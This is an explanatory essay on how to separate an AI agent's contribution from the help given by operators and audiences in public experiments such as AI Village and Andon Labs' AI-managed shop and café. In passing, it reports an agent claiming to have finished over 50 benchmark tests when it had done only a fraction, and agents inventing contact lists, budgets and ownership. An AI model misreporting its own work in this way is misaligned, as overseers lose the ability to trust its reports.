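# Who achieved the result: separating an AI agent's contribution from its operators' and its audience's in public experiments

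## Public agent experiments and what their success claims assert

In a public agent experiment, an AI model pursues an open-ended goal for days or months while outsiders watch. The model might raise money for a charity, run a shop or play Pokémon. It acts as an agent, which means it uses tools to take a series of actions toward the goal. For instance, it might click a button, look at the new screen and then choose the next click. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools, memory and helper programs that turn the model's output into actions, including, for example, a program that takes a screenshot after every click. The operators are the people who build, fund, run and repair the experiment, such as the engineer who fixes the screenshot program when it breaks. The audience is everyone outside the operating team who watches, advises, helps, buys or donates. A viewer who types a tip into a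 public chat is part of the audience.

Many writers say "harness" for scaffold, and some count it as part of the agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* gives the common shorthand "Agent = Model + Harness", and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) treats a test of "an agent" as a test of harness and model together. This convention is sensible for someone choosing a product, but because people usually write the harness, it counts their work as the agent's.

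*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) treats public agent experiments as a research method. It distinguishes them from ordinary benchmarks by five traits: a live setting, a task that would take a person days or weeks, only one or a few tasks, permission for people to step in when the agent meets an incidental obstacle, and close reading of the logs instead of an average score. No single trait determines whether an experiment qualifies. A Pokémon stream qualifies although the game is a closed environment, and so does Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude model run an office shop. Kapoor and colleagues defend human help because a crashed server can stop an agent that could otherwise do the task, and the operators must clear the obstacle to find out how far the agent would get. But this help makes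 it hard to separate the agent's accomplishment from the people's contribution, so a headline can overstate the agent's autonomy.

### AI Village

AI Village, which the non-profit AI Digest has run on weekdays since April 2025, is among the best-documented public experiments with AI agents. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that its operators set 16 goals for 19 models from April to December 2025. Each agent had its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google Workspace account and a place in a shared group chat. The goals ranged from fundraising to chess and took between 20 and 80 hours each. Four agents ran for two hours a day in the spring, and by the last quarter ten ran for four to five hours. Anyone could watch live or read the chat, the agents' memories and their reasoning afterward. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent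 Systems)*, Kozobarich counted 27 agents running eight hours a day in 2026 and described the Village as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment.

*How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026) describes how the server runs each agent in a loop. The server sends the model a prompt containing the operators' description of its situation and tools, the agent's own memory notes and the latest events. The model picks one action, and the server carries it out, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt. About every 40 actions, the agent writes down what it should remember and starts a new session with those notes. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so a mistaken entry can affect work on a later, unrelated task.

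At first any viewer could write in the agents' chat. The operators later ended this, but their accounts differ on when. Tekofsky says it happened midway through a merchandise-selling goal, which AI Digest's timeline dates from 26 June to mid-July 2025. Binksmith says the chat was open from April to August. The two accounts therefore conflict on whether viewers could coach the agents in chat on anything they achieved in late July.

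### Terms for describing a run

In the table, examples that begin with "suppose" are invented and the others come from AI Village.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Everything the operators supply before the run starts, such as the goal, money, tools, staff and legal standing | A Google account and a GitHub account for each agent |
| Run | One continuous attempt with one memory state, from its start to its end or reset | An agent's months of work on successive goals with the same notes |
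| Restart | Ending a run and beginning again, with or without the old memory and the old scaffold | Suppose operators wipe a confused agent's notes and set the same goal again |
| Intervention | Any operator act during a run that changes the agent's knowledge, powers or instructions | Staff post a message that steers the agents back to their goal |
| Suggestion | Advice from the audience that reaches the agent, which adopts it by acting on it | Suppose a viewer recommends a file-sharing site and the agent uses it |
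| Human-driven result | A part of the outcome that a person's own work, contacts or money produced and the agent's actions did not obtain | Suppose a viewer, unasked, persuades an employer to donate |
| Run-hour | An hour in which the experiment is running | Five days at three hours a day make 15 run-hours |
| Agent-hour | A run-hour multiplied by the number of agents at work | Seven agents over those five days make 105 agent-hours |
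| Counterfactual | What would have happened had one input been absent and the rest stayed the same | The sum the agents would have raised with no viewers in the chat |
| Intervention log | A dated list of every intervention, suggestion, scaffold change and restart, with its source and effect | Suppose an entry reads: "3 June, staff, said the form was broken, agents switched to email" |

Run-hours and agent-hours are easy to confuse. AI Digest's timeline gives "15 agent hours" for a five-day goal in August 2025. The Village was then running seven agents for three hours a day, so the figure counts run-hours. Dividing the week's interventions by 15 would therefore overstate the rate per agent-hour sevenfold.

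### How people affect the outcome

Operators have the most influence before an agent starts acting. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is an extreme case. Each agent's owner writes files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules, and these files shape every post even if the owner never sends another message. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the result as closer to a programmable persona than an independent actor.

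Operators can send messages after a run has begun. Binksmith estimates that the Village's operators send an opening message for each goal and perhaps one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week, mostly to explain the scaffold or redirect agents that have strayed. Staff also approve or refuse each request to contact a stranger, so they influence which plans go ahead even when they give no advice. Operators can also change the scaffold. For example, when the Gemini agents kept making the same mistakes, the operators gave them a standing instruction to look up a button's coordinates before clicking it.

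Restarts matter because an agent's memory can hurt its performance. Tekofsky describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro filled its notes with reports of interface errors and came to treat each new misclick as another system bug. A reset would have removed its expectation of bugs, along with anything useful in the notes.

The audience contributes advice, labour and money. In the Village's first week, a viewer suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet use ChatGPT to make a profile picture, and it did (Binksmith, 2025, *Introducing the AI Village*). Later, 39 people contributed labour by taking part in an experiment the agents had designed. Viewers also gave most of the roughly $2,000 the agents raised in 2025, according to *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026).

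Human involvement does not necessarily improve an agent's result. *Season 1 Recap* (Tekofsky, 2025) lists visitors who got the agents to make arcade games, watch cat videos and give maths tutoring in Spanish. But a human also pointed out that one agent had invented the email address it kept trying to write to, a problem that debugging could not fix. When the operators closed the chat, they removed both the help and the hindrance, so the net effect is unclear. Operators can also worsen a result by refusing a plan that would have worked or by grouping agents that mislead one another. In the Village, o3 hallucinated a 93-person contact list, and the other agents wasted more than eight hours on it.

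Without a log, outsiders can only infer how much people did. Li (2026) tried to infer this in *The Moltbook Illusion*, after Moltbook agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity. Most agents there wake on a fixed schedule, every four hours or more, so Li reasoned that prompting an agent by hand would make its posting times less regular. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced. By that measure, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

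Li was able to check the method when the site went down for 44 hours and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the authors active in the first six hours afterwards, compared with 36.9% overall. This is decent evidence that posting times reflect something about human attention, but the measure is coarse. Faulty hosting also produces irregular gaps, and promotional wording in the posts, a possible sign of human involvement, showed no association with timing. An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may also be repeating beliefs that its owner wrote into a file.

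### Four claims in one headline

"AI agent publishes an iPhone app" can mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence. It can be an existence claim (this happened at least once), an autonomy claim (the agent can do this unaided), a progress claim (newer agents do it better) or a ranking claim (agent A beats agent B).

One well-documented case is enough for an existence claim, provided somebody checks the outcome. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, in which an agent may write that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The two differed in the Village, where Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them.

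A claim that an agent acted autonomously requires a record of the help it received and a judgement about each instance. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, had Claude Opus 4.6, in a scaffold called OpenClaw, build a simple breathing-exercise app and take it through Apple's review. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The agent caused the fifth by failing to find login details it had already received, so the paper reports one avoidable intervention. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that attributing the crash to infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgement call. They also report about eight person-hours of set-up and two dry runs, which the count of five excludes.

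"Can" is ambiguous as well. Anthropic describes two measures: pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 42% chance of succeeding every time. A single public run is weak evidence of an agent's success rate. Even an agent that succeeds one time in twenty will sometimes succeed on its first attempt, and people will hear about that attempt rather than the failures.

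Supporting a claim of progress requires changing the model while keeping the goal, scaffold and audience the same. During 2025 the Village's operators changed the models, but also the goals, the running hours, the number of agents and the viewers' access to the chat. Kapoor and colleagues add that the internet itself changes, so an agent attempting the same task a year later has more information available. Comparisons within a single goal are better. Tekofsky notes that in one chess tournament Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8. These counts measure pace, not skill, and the two agents had very different memories.

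Ranking claims are the hardest to support because they require repeated runs of each agent under the same conditions. Long runs are expensive, so evaluators can afford few, and *Transect* (2026) warns that this leaves final scores vulnerable to chance and isolated anecdotes. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. A further problem with the Village's chess result is that DeepSeek's agent won the tournament with help from Stockfish, a chess program.

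Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs" and "not controlled measurements". Each event shows that one combination of model, scaffold, memory, fellow agents, operators and audience produced a result once, but not how common such results are. Testing an autonomy claim would require removing the people, and testing a progress or ranking claim would require changing only the model. The main run did neither, so its events alone establish only existence claims.

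Tekofsky's stated limitations support the same conclusion. Each model had one instance with one memory state, and the agents interfered with each other. The general-purpose scaffold and the emphasis on clicking through graphical interfaces may also have kept the models from showing abilities that a specialised set-up would have revealed, so the results could understate what the models can do as easily as overstate it.

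Even so, the same retrospective describes later achievements as "almost fully autonomous" and says that late-2025 agents substantially outperformed earlier ones and that Claude agents led on nearly every goal. These claims may well be true. Closing the chat is evidence for the first, and the operators ran some side tests in which single agents typically did about as well as the whole group. But they give no figures for those tests, so the broader claims deserve less confidence than the reported events. The survey by Kapoor and colleagues, with Tekofsky among its authors, omits some of the caution. It lists the human role in AI Village as "Setup-only", which fits neither the months of open chat nor the weekly steering messages.

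### Cause, credit and ability

Who caused a result, who deserves credit for it and what the agent could have done alone are separate questions, and for the iPhone app they have different answers. Apple requires a person to approve the public release, so whoever approved it was a cause of the app's publication. Hardly anyone would say that this person deserves much credit for it. Apple's rule, rather than a lack of skill, kept the agent from publishing the app alone.

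Credit is less clear-cut for the missing login details. A team member suggested reusing the old ones, and while searching for them the agent found a different key that let it carry on. Without the suggestion, it might have found that key later or not at all. Only further runs without the suggestion could show how much it mattered. Even then, people could disagree about credit, because it also depends on how much weight they give to effort, skill and intention.

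A viewer can also be a cause of the result without deserving any credit for it. If someone talks a fundraising agent into an afternoon of cat videos, they affect the final total, but the agent might have raised more alone.

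## Listing what the operators supplied before the run

An agent cannot have produced anything that was in place before its first action, so an audit of a success claim starts with an inventory of the set-up. Operators can write this inventory on the first day, before anyone knows how the run will end, which makes it harder to leave out an input that later proves embarrassing.

The first entry is the goal, quoted exactly, with the name of whoever wrote it. An agent told to make a profit may refuse a discount that an agent told to be friendly would grant. The second entry is the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before any other input. It may contain much more than the goal, such as advice on haggling with suppliers. The inventory also covers the budget, the tools, the accounts with banks and websites, the premises and the staff. It should name the company or person legally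 bound by the agent's contracts, because an AI model cannot legally enter into one. It should also record the choice of model and the acts that the operators reserve for people, such as signing a lease.

The list of what the operators supplied needs to be long for Andon Labs' two businesses of 2026. The company builds tests for AI agents, and AI Engineer's *Andon Labs* describes its main customers as AI labs. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each managed by an agent.

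### Andon Market

The shop is in Cow Hollow, an expensive district of San Francisco. Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease there and gave an agent named Luna a company credit card, internet access and the task of opening a store, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, also had a phone number, an email address and a view through the security cameras. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna started with $100,000 and the goal of turning a profit. Luna picked the workers, but Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so their wages do not depend on the shop's earnings.

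Luna had wide freedom within these limits. Andon Labs said in a launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, that it had left Luna to "do whatever it wanted" with the space. Luna designed a boutique for gifts and household goods and found painters for it on Yelp. It advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired the staff. Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) credits Luna with setting the prices and choosing the products, which included the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* also credits it with the opening hours and the supplier contracts. *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name thirteen days after the opening, reported consignment deals with local artists and a new book club.

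The staff count as a contribution from both Luna and Andon Labs, because Luna chose the people and Andon Labs provided the means to employ them. Fortune reports two full-time hires and Pirate Wires reports three hires. These counts could both be right, because the employee Pirate Wires interviewed worked part-time. A list of staff and their hours would settle the number. The hours matter because every paid hour of human work contributes to the sales.

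Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders rightly thought unlikely. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon in September 2026. Screens on the wall displayed its sales, and the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Revenue was far below the token cost, the fee for the text the model reads and writes.

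That $40,000 fall is hard to interpret without knowing which bills come out of Luna's budget. San Francisco's minimum wage is above $19 an hour, so two full-time workers would earn more than $30,000 in five months. That would leave less than $10,000 for rent, fitting-out and stock, and the shop's sales did not even cover the cost of its tokens. Andon Labs probably pays some of these bills from other funds. If so, the shop has lost more than $40,000.

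### The Stockholm café

The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* reports that the version is reportedly 3.1 Pro and that Andon Labs secured the lease and provided the starting capital. According to the Associated Press (2026), Andon Labs told Mona to try to run the café at a profit, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operating details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. This summary came from an Andon Labs employee, so Mona's actual instructions may have contained more. Because Mona could ask for new tools, a list of its tools from the first day could soon be out of date.

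Mona then did much of what a human manager would do before opening. It arranged contracts for electricity and internet, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and Indeed, and opened accounts with wholesalers. These steps are the best evidence that the agent contributed, because a lease and a bank balance alone would not have produced a licensed café.

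Its ordering was much worse. For a tiny café, Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. According to an Andon Labs post quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona bought 22.5 kg of the tomatoes for sandwiches because fresh ones spoiled too fast. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. On days when Mona missed the bakeries' deadline for bread, the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. They eventually put its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

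So the baristas supplied knowledge of kitchens as well as labour. Mona had recruited them and deserves some credit for their presence, but the baristas made the judgement about the eggs.

The set-up can also hold an agent back. The Andon Labs employee blamed the ordering on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Once an old order dropped out of that window, Mona had no memory of placing it. Some of the duplicates might have been prevented if the scaffold had shown the model a stock list before every order. The operators chose whether to provide one, so the waste may reflect the scaffold as much as Gemini.

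By May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales, and less than $5,000 of its budget of just over $21,000 remained. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) calculated that Mona had used up more than $16,000, and blamed needless supplies. The Associated Press attributed much of the spending to one-time set-up costs, which is more plausible because napkins, gloves and canned tomatoes are cheap.

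The $16,000 is also ambiguous, because it is the fall in the balance. If the café's takings went back into the balance, Mona had spent nearly $22,000 and the café was about $16,000 down. If Andon Labs kept the takings separate, Mona had spent about $16,000 and the café was about $10,000 down.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) came out three days after Landymore's article, which described the same café as heading out of business. A café can have brisk sales while its balance shrinks, especially in its first month, and a headline can be based on either fact. Reporting sales, costs and remaining capital together leaves less room for such selective headlines.

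*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's token costs equalled or exceeded the takings. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* estimated 50 to 80 visitors a day early on, but visitors and purchases are not directly comparable. It also dates the $5,700 to the first two weeks, which makes about $400 a day. Ten purchases would have to average $40 each to match that, so daily sales had almost certainly fallen.

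### Testing the phrase "zero human decision-makers"

Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson describes this way of running a business as having zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune. Y Combinator, one of the company's investors, uses the similar phrase "without humans in the loop" in its site profile, *Andon Labs*.

The inventory shows that both phrases are wrong about the largest decisions. People chose the two cities, the addresses, the starting capital, the models and the goals. In Stockholm they also chose the type of business by instructing Mona to run a café. Andon Labs set the terms of employment in San Francisco, and when Luna recommended dismissing a worker there, people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

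Petersson might mean only that no person makes the everyday trading decisions. That fits the choice of stock and prices, which reporters consistently credit to the agents, but it fits the work on the shop floor less well. A clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that it was "almost like I'm running the store". The clerk sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room, because going there would leave the sales floor unattended. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called Luna "a damn near non-entity". The staff is very small, and the clerk also thought Luna a "decent manager", but these employees see the work every day.

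Reporters disagree about how much approval Luna needs. The publication Sources reported that it has authority over every meaningful decision about the store, while the SFGate reporter wrote that people still have to rubber-stamp any decision it makes. A published list of what Luna can't do without human approval would settle the matter.

Luna's own account of its position can't replace such a list, because a model can call itself an owner without holding any property. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna claimed to own and operate the shop, though it also mentioned a board of advisers at Andon Labs. Andon Market's home page also calls the shop "AI-owned" and gives Luna the title of owner. But Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff, so the company owes the rent and the wages.

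A defender of Petersson's phrase could reply that every business starts with capital and law. Human managers also work in premises that someone else leased, for a company that someone else registered, and they still get the credit for their sales. This reply is right if the claim is about what the agent did with its inputs and compares it with a manager who received the same ones.

Andon Labs came closer to that condition in a benchmark it published in December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses. Every business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and the same trading rules, and the operators allowed no human help. All 15 lost money. The average loss per business, calculated from the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*,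 was $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $256 for Gemini 4 Neon.

Unequal capital or tools cannot explain these differences, but luck easily could, since each model ran only five businesses. The scoring rule is also part of the set-up and needs as much attention as the money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales, while the Claude businesses made 11, and an agent that spent nothing for 77 hours would have beaten all three.

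The defence fails when the claim is that an agent founded a business or can support itself. Human founders usually have to persuade an investor and a landlord, and those who can't never open. Luna and Mona did not have to pass that test. Their backer, Andon Labs, is also much more patient than an ordinary investor, who would worry about a shop that earns less than its manager's token bill. Andon Labs learns from the experiment and gains attention from it even when the shop loses money. In September 2026 it opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform on which other people can hand a business over to agents. The fact that the shop was still open after five months is therefore weak evidence of how well it was trading.

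### Publicity as an input to sales

Andon Market, a gift shop, was on the front page of The New York Times in its first month, and its home page now advertises that coverage along with reports by USA Today and NBC News. The shop attracted this attention because its manager, Luna, was an AI. The operators had decided on an AI manager before Luna chose any products, and they announced it in a launch post. This publicity brings in customers whom another shop would have to pay to reach, so it belongs on the list of what the operators supplied, along with the lease and the cash. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, called the shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs and admitted that reporting on it helped the company.

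*On Running a Real Business* concedes that some customers come because they are curious about the AI, but argues that only the quality of the shop can bring them back. The Associated Press also found that many of the café's customers were amused to visit a business managed by an AI. Business Today (2026) claims that most people in the café do not know its manager is an AI. This is hard to believe, because the room has a telephone for questioning the agent, a large screen showing its bank balance and a shelf of its mistakes.

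Curious visitors do not always buy. When IEEE Spectrum spoke to the clerk at Andon Market about an hour into a shift, two customers had come in, and both had taken free pins and stickers without buying anything. Showing off the agent can even get in the way of a sale. The SFGate reporter could not buy a drink from the clerk at the counter and had to order it from Luna by telephone, and Luna at first mistook the drink's name, "Olipop", for "lollipop". If the operators required customers to order by telephone, they handicapped Luna, and the lost time counts against Luna only if Luna made that rule.

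The agents also did some promotion themselves. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* records that Mona hosted events about AI agents and accepted a loss on one of them for the exposure. Organising these events is the agent's work, but part of their appeal comes from the novelty the operators supplied.

To measure the effect of publicity, operators would need a similar shop whose customers did not know that an AI ran it. It would be easier to ask buyers how they heard of the place and publish daily sales next to the dates of major coverage. If curiosity drove the café's early sales, that would explain its decline between spring and autumn. Poor stock control or the change of season could also have caused the decline, and the published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

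### Set-up facts that a report should state

Each entry should describe the position on the first day and name whoever made the choice.

| Set-up fact | What to state |
|---|---|
| Goal | The exact wording, its author and the rule for scoring success |
| System prompt and memory | The full text, with any cuts marked, and how the agent keeps and retrieves old information |
| Model | The name and version, and the operators' reason for choosing it |
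| Money | The starting sum, who pays for rent, wages and tokens, and whether sales go back into the balance |
| Tools and accounts | Every tool and account, its spending limit and the procedure for requesting more |
| Legal identity | The company or person that signs contracts, holds permits and employs staff |
| Premises | The location, the rent and the length of the lease |
| Staff | Their number, hours and pay, and what they may decide without asking the agent |
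| Reserved acts | Everything that needs a person's approval, and everything that only the agent may do |
| Publicity | The operators' announcements, the following they already had and any coverage before opening |

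## Counting operator messages and rescues during the run

An inventory of the set-up doesn't cover what operators do after the agent starts. They can still change the result by sending the agent a message, freeing it when it gets stuck or doing part of the task themselves. To judge a claim of success, an outsider needs to know how often operators intervened and how much of the result each intervention determined.

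### Six grades of intervention

Interventions differ in how much of the agent's task the operator takes over. The examples in this table are invented and concern an agent looking for a party venue.

| Grade | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplying a fact | Tells the agent something it did not know | "The town hall closes at six." |
| 2. Correcting a false belief | Tells the agent that something it believes is wrong | "You have no budget for this." |
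| 3. Pointing to an overlooked option | Mentions a possibility and leaves the agent free to ignore it | "Some cafés lend out their back room." |
| 4. Giving an order | Tells the agent to do something but leaves the main choice to it | "Settle on a place by Friday." |
| 5. Taking the decision | Makes the main choice | "Hold it at the town hall." |
| 6. Doing the work | Carries out a step of the task | The operator books the town hall. |

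When parts of a message have different grades, each part needs its own entry. Polite wording does not lower the grade. If an operator asks "Are you sure about the town hall?" three times in a row, the question is close to an order.

The grade describes the kind of help, not its effect. An agent may ignore an order from the operator but change its whole plan after being told a single fact. Judging the effect means asking whether the result would have happened if the operator had said nothing.

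A raw count of operator messages doesn't show what kind of help an agent received or how much it mattered. If one agent receives thirty spelling corrections and another receives one message telling it which product to sell, the second agent received far less help by the count, even though its operator made a major business decision for it. Operators can also lower the count without helping less by putting five instructions into one message.

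### The Resonance event

In May 2025, the four agents in AI Village took on the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. On 18 June, people gathered in Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear "Resonance", the agents' interactive science-fiction story. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* puts the attendance at 23 and calls the gathering the first event organised by AI.

The sources seem to disagree about how long the work took, mainly because they count different things. The start on 16 May and the event were 33 days apart, but the agents worked only on weekdays, for two hours a day, which makes 24 working days and 48 run-hours. AI Digest's timeline page for the goal, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, again labels the run-hours "agent hours", but the agent-hours totalled 192.

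Most of that timeline page is a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The summary conflicts in places with *PRIMARY HOPE*, an account by the event's volunteer host, Larissa Schiavo. Schiavo offered to help on 17 June, but the summary gives the date as 16 June. She remembers the audience voting for the hero to join the government's side, but the summary describes a vote to trust the hero's rebel friend. The page is more reliable where it reproduces the operators' messages word for word.

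Most of the dates in the next table come from its day numbers. "Adam" is one of the Village's operators. The grades and the answers in the last column are judgements that other readers could dispute.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Grade | Would the event have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 15 May | Operators hinted that writing a story was a modest goal, and the agents added a 100-person event, an idea from Twitter | 3 | Probably not, because the agents had planned only a story |
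| 16 May to 9 June | The agents emailed a few venues and booked none. A viewer offered to phone a library for them, then noticed that it took bookings online | 3 | Yes, because they never got the library |
| 19 May | Adam told a newly added agent, o4-mini, that it was making things up | 2 | Yes. Operators replaced o4-mini three days later |
| 22 May | Adam stepped in after Gemini 2.5 Pro had announced more than 40 times that it would stop using its computer | Unclear, 4 or 6 | Probably, with one agent fewer |
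| 3 to 13 June | Viewers, and later Adam, told the agents that records they were hunting for, including a 93-person contact list, did not exist | 2 | Probably, because the agents kept searching anyway |
| 10 June | Adam told the agents to stop looking for venues and pick a public park, without getting a permit | 4 and 5 | Probably not by 18 June |
| 11 June | Viewers taught the agents to paste links with Ctrl-V instead of retyping them | 3 | Perhaps, with fewer guests |
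| Mid-June | Operators promised to supply someone to stream the event and told the agents to find a host | 6 and 4 | Uncertain, because the agents might not have looked for a host |
| 17 June | Schiavo answered a tweet in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for a host | None, because the agent obtained this help | Yes, because two guests had also agreed to host |
| 18 June | Schiavo found that one branch of the story made no sense and asked the agents to fix it | 2 | Yes, with a hole in the story |
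| 18 June | A running group gave the guests its leftover pizza | None, a coincidence | Yes |

Between 16 May and the event, the table lists five operator acts, or about one for every ten run-hours. Three of them probably made little difference to whether the event took place, but the message of 10 June mattered more than this low rate suggests. By then the agents had searched for a venue for more than three weeks but had sent only eight emails to venues between them. The places they found required permits, charity status or, in one case, at least $7,500. The agents had no money, although o3 had invented a budget. Once Adam told them to use a park, o3 immediately chose Dolores Park.

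The speed of that choice shows that the agents could pick a site. They might have thought of a park themselves, since o3 had been reading the city parks department's website from the first day. But they would also have had to decide to do without a permit, and nothing in their search suggests that they were about to. (The instruction about the permit appears only in the model-written summary, but AI Digest's staff confirm the rest of the order.) Without the message, the agents might have held an event later in the summer or none at all.

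Another way to measure the order's effect is to record what the agents had achieved just before it. On 9 June they had a story but no venue or host. According to AI Digest's recap, they set up the sign-up form and started promoting the event only after they had a park.

The corrections about the contact list would make up most of a raw message count, but they had very little effect. AI Digest reports that several people repeatedly told the agents the list had never existed, but that the agents had copied the false belief into their notes and kept looking for it for four days. On 13 June Adam told them "categorically" that they had not lost any responses to their sign-up form. Three days later Claude Opus 4 opened the form and found eight genuine sign-ups. Adam's statement may have been accurate, because nobody had lost those eight. But if the agents took it to mean that no one had signed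 up, it may have delayed the discovery.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet deserves credit for finding a host, even though the operators had told the agents to look for one. Schiavo then did a lot that no agent could do, including reading the story aloud, bringing a laptop and a satellite internet terminal, counting the votes and using a pair of earphones as a microphone for the stream. A friend of the Village's developers ran the stream.

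It is less clear who brought in the guests. Schiavo writes that they were mostly people Schiavo knew, including a boss and a fiancé, along with others interested in AI safety, so some of the attendance may be due to a human rather than the agents. But Schiavo does not mention inviting anyone, and one guest flew in from Texas. Sonnet's first email to Schiavo, sent 15 minutes after the offer to help, already predicted 20 to 25 guests. This is only weak evidence that the guests would have come without Schiavo, because these agents often invented figures. The operators could have settled this by asking the guests how they had heard of the event.

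The pizza is a simpler case. After the reading, the agents wanted to reward Schiavo with food, and Schiavo asked for cheese pizza. While they were trying one delivery website after another without a credit card, a stranger in running clothes offered the group some cheese pizzas left over from his club's picnic. AI Digest calls this a remarkable coincidence, and Schiavo only jokes that an agent might have arranged it. Someone who had only the agents' log and a photograph of the guests eating would probably conclude that the order had gone through. An outsider needs evidence that connects the agent to the outcome, such as a receipt, before crediting the agent with it.

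The agents did much of the organising. They wrote the story and the slides, publicised the event, found the host and repaired a slide while the audience waited. The operators chose the kind of venue, arranged the stream and influenced the goal. AI Digest opens its recap by saying that the agents chose the goal, and only later mentions the hint that led them to add an event. The hint was mild, but an outsider who read only the opening would think the choice was unprompted.

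### Luna's first dismissal

In mid-August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna, the agent managing its San Francisco shop, had decided to dismiss a worker. The company knew of no AI boss that had done this before. The story spread under headlines such as *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026).

The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under the staff handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). But Luna lost track of the handbook. It formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder. On one shift, the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. 凤凰网's *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that Luna at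 one point told the worker not to worry too much about being late.

Andon Labs' staff then stepped in and told Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the worker was the right fit. Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that a staff member then told Luna the worker had already received warnings, and Luna changed its recommendation to dismissal. It cited the lateness, a breach of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. People at Andon Labs reviewed the case and carried out the dismissal. Pirate Wires adds that Luna had advised breaking the news in a conversation, so a person had to do it.

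The first message was an order (grade 4) that included a strong hint (grade 3). The second message supplied a fact (grade 1). The review was a decision (grade 5), because the reviewers could have refused or chosen the milder alternative. Carrying out the dismissal was work (grade 6).

The second message had the lowest grade and a large effect. The effect is unusually easy to see because Luna answered after each message, choosing a warning after the first and dismissal after the second. The new fact was a good reason to change the answer, since Luna's own rules put a warning before dismissal. But models also tend to treat a follow-up question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. An operator who keeps prompting until the answer changes, and then stops, has influenced the answer just by choosing when to stop.

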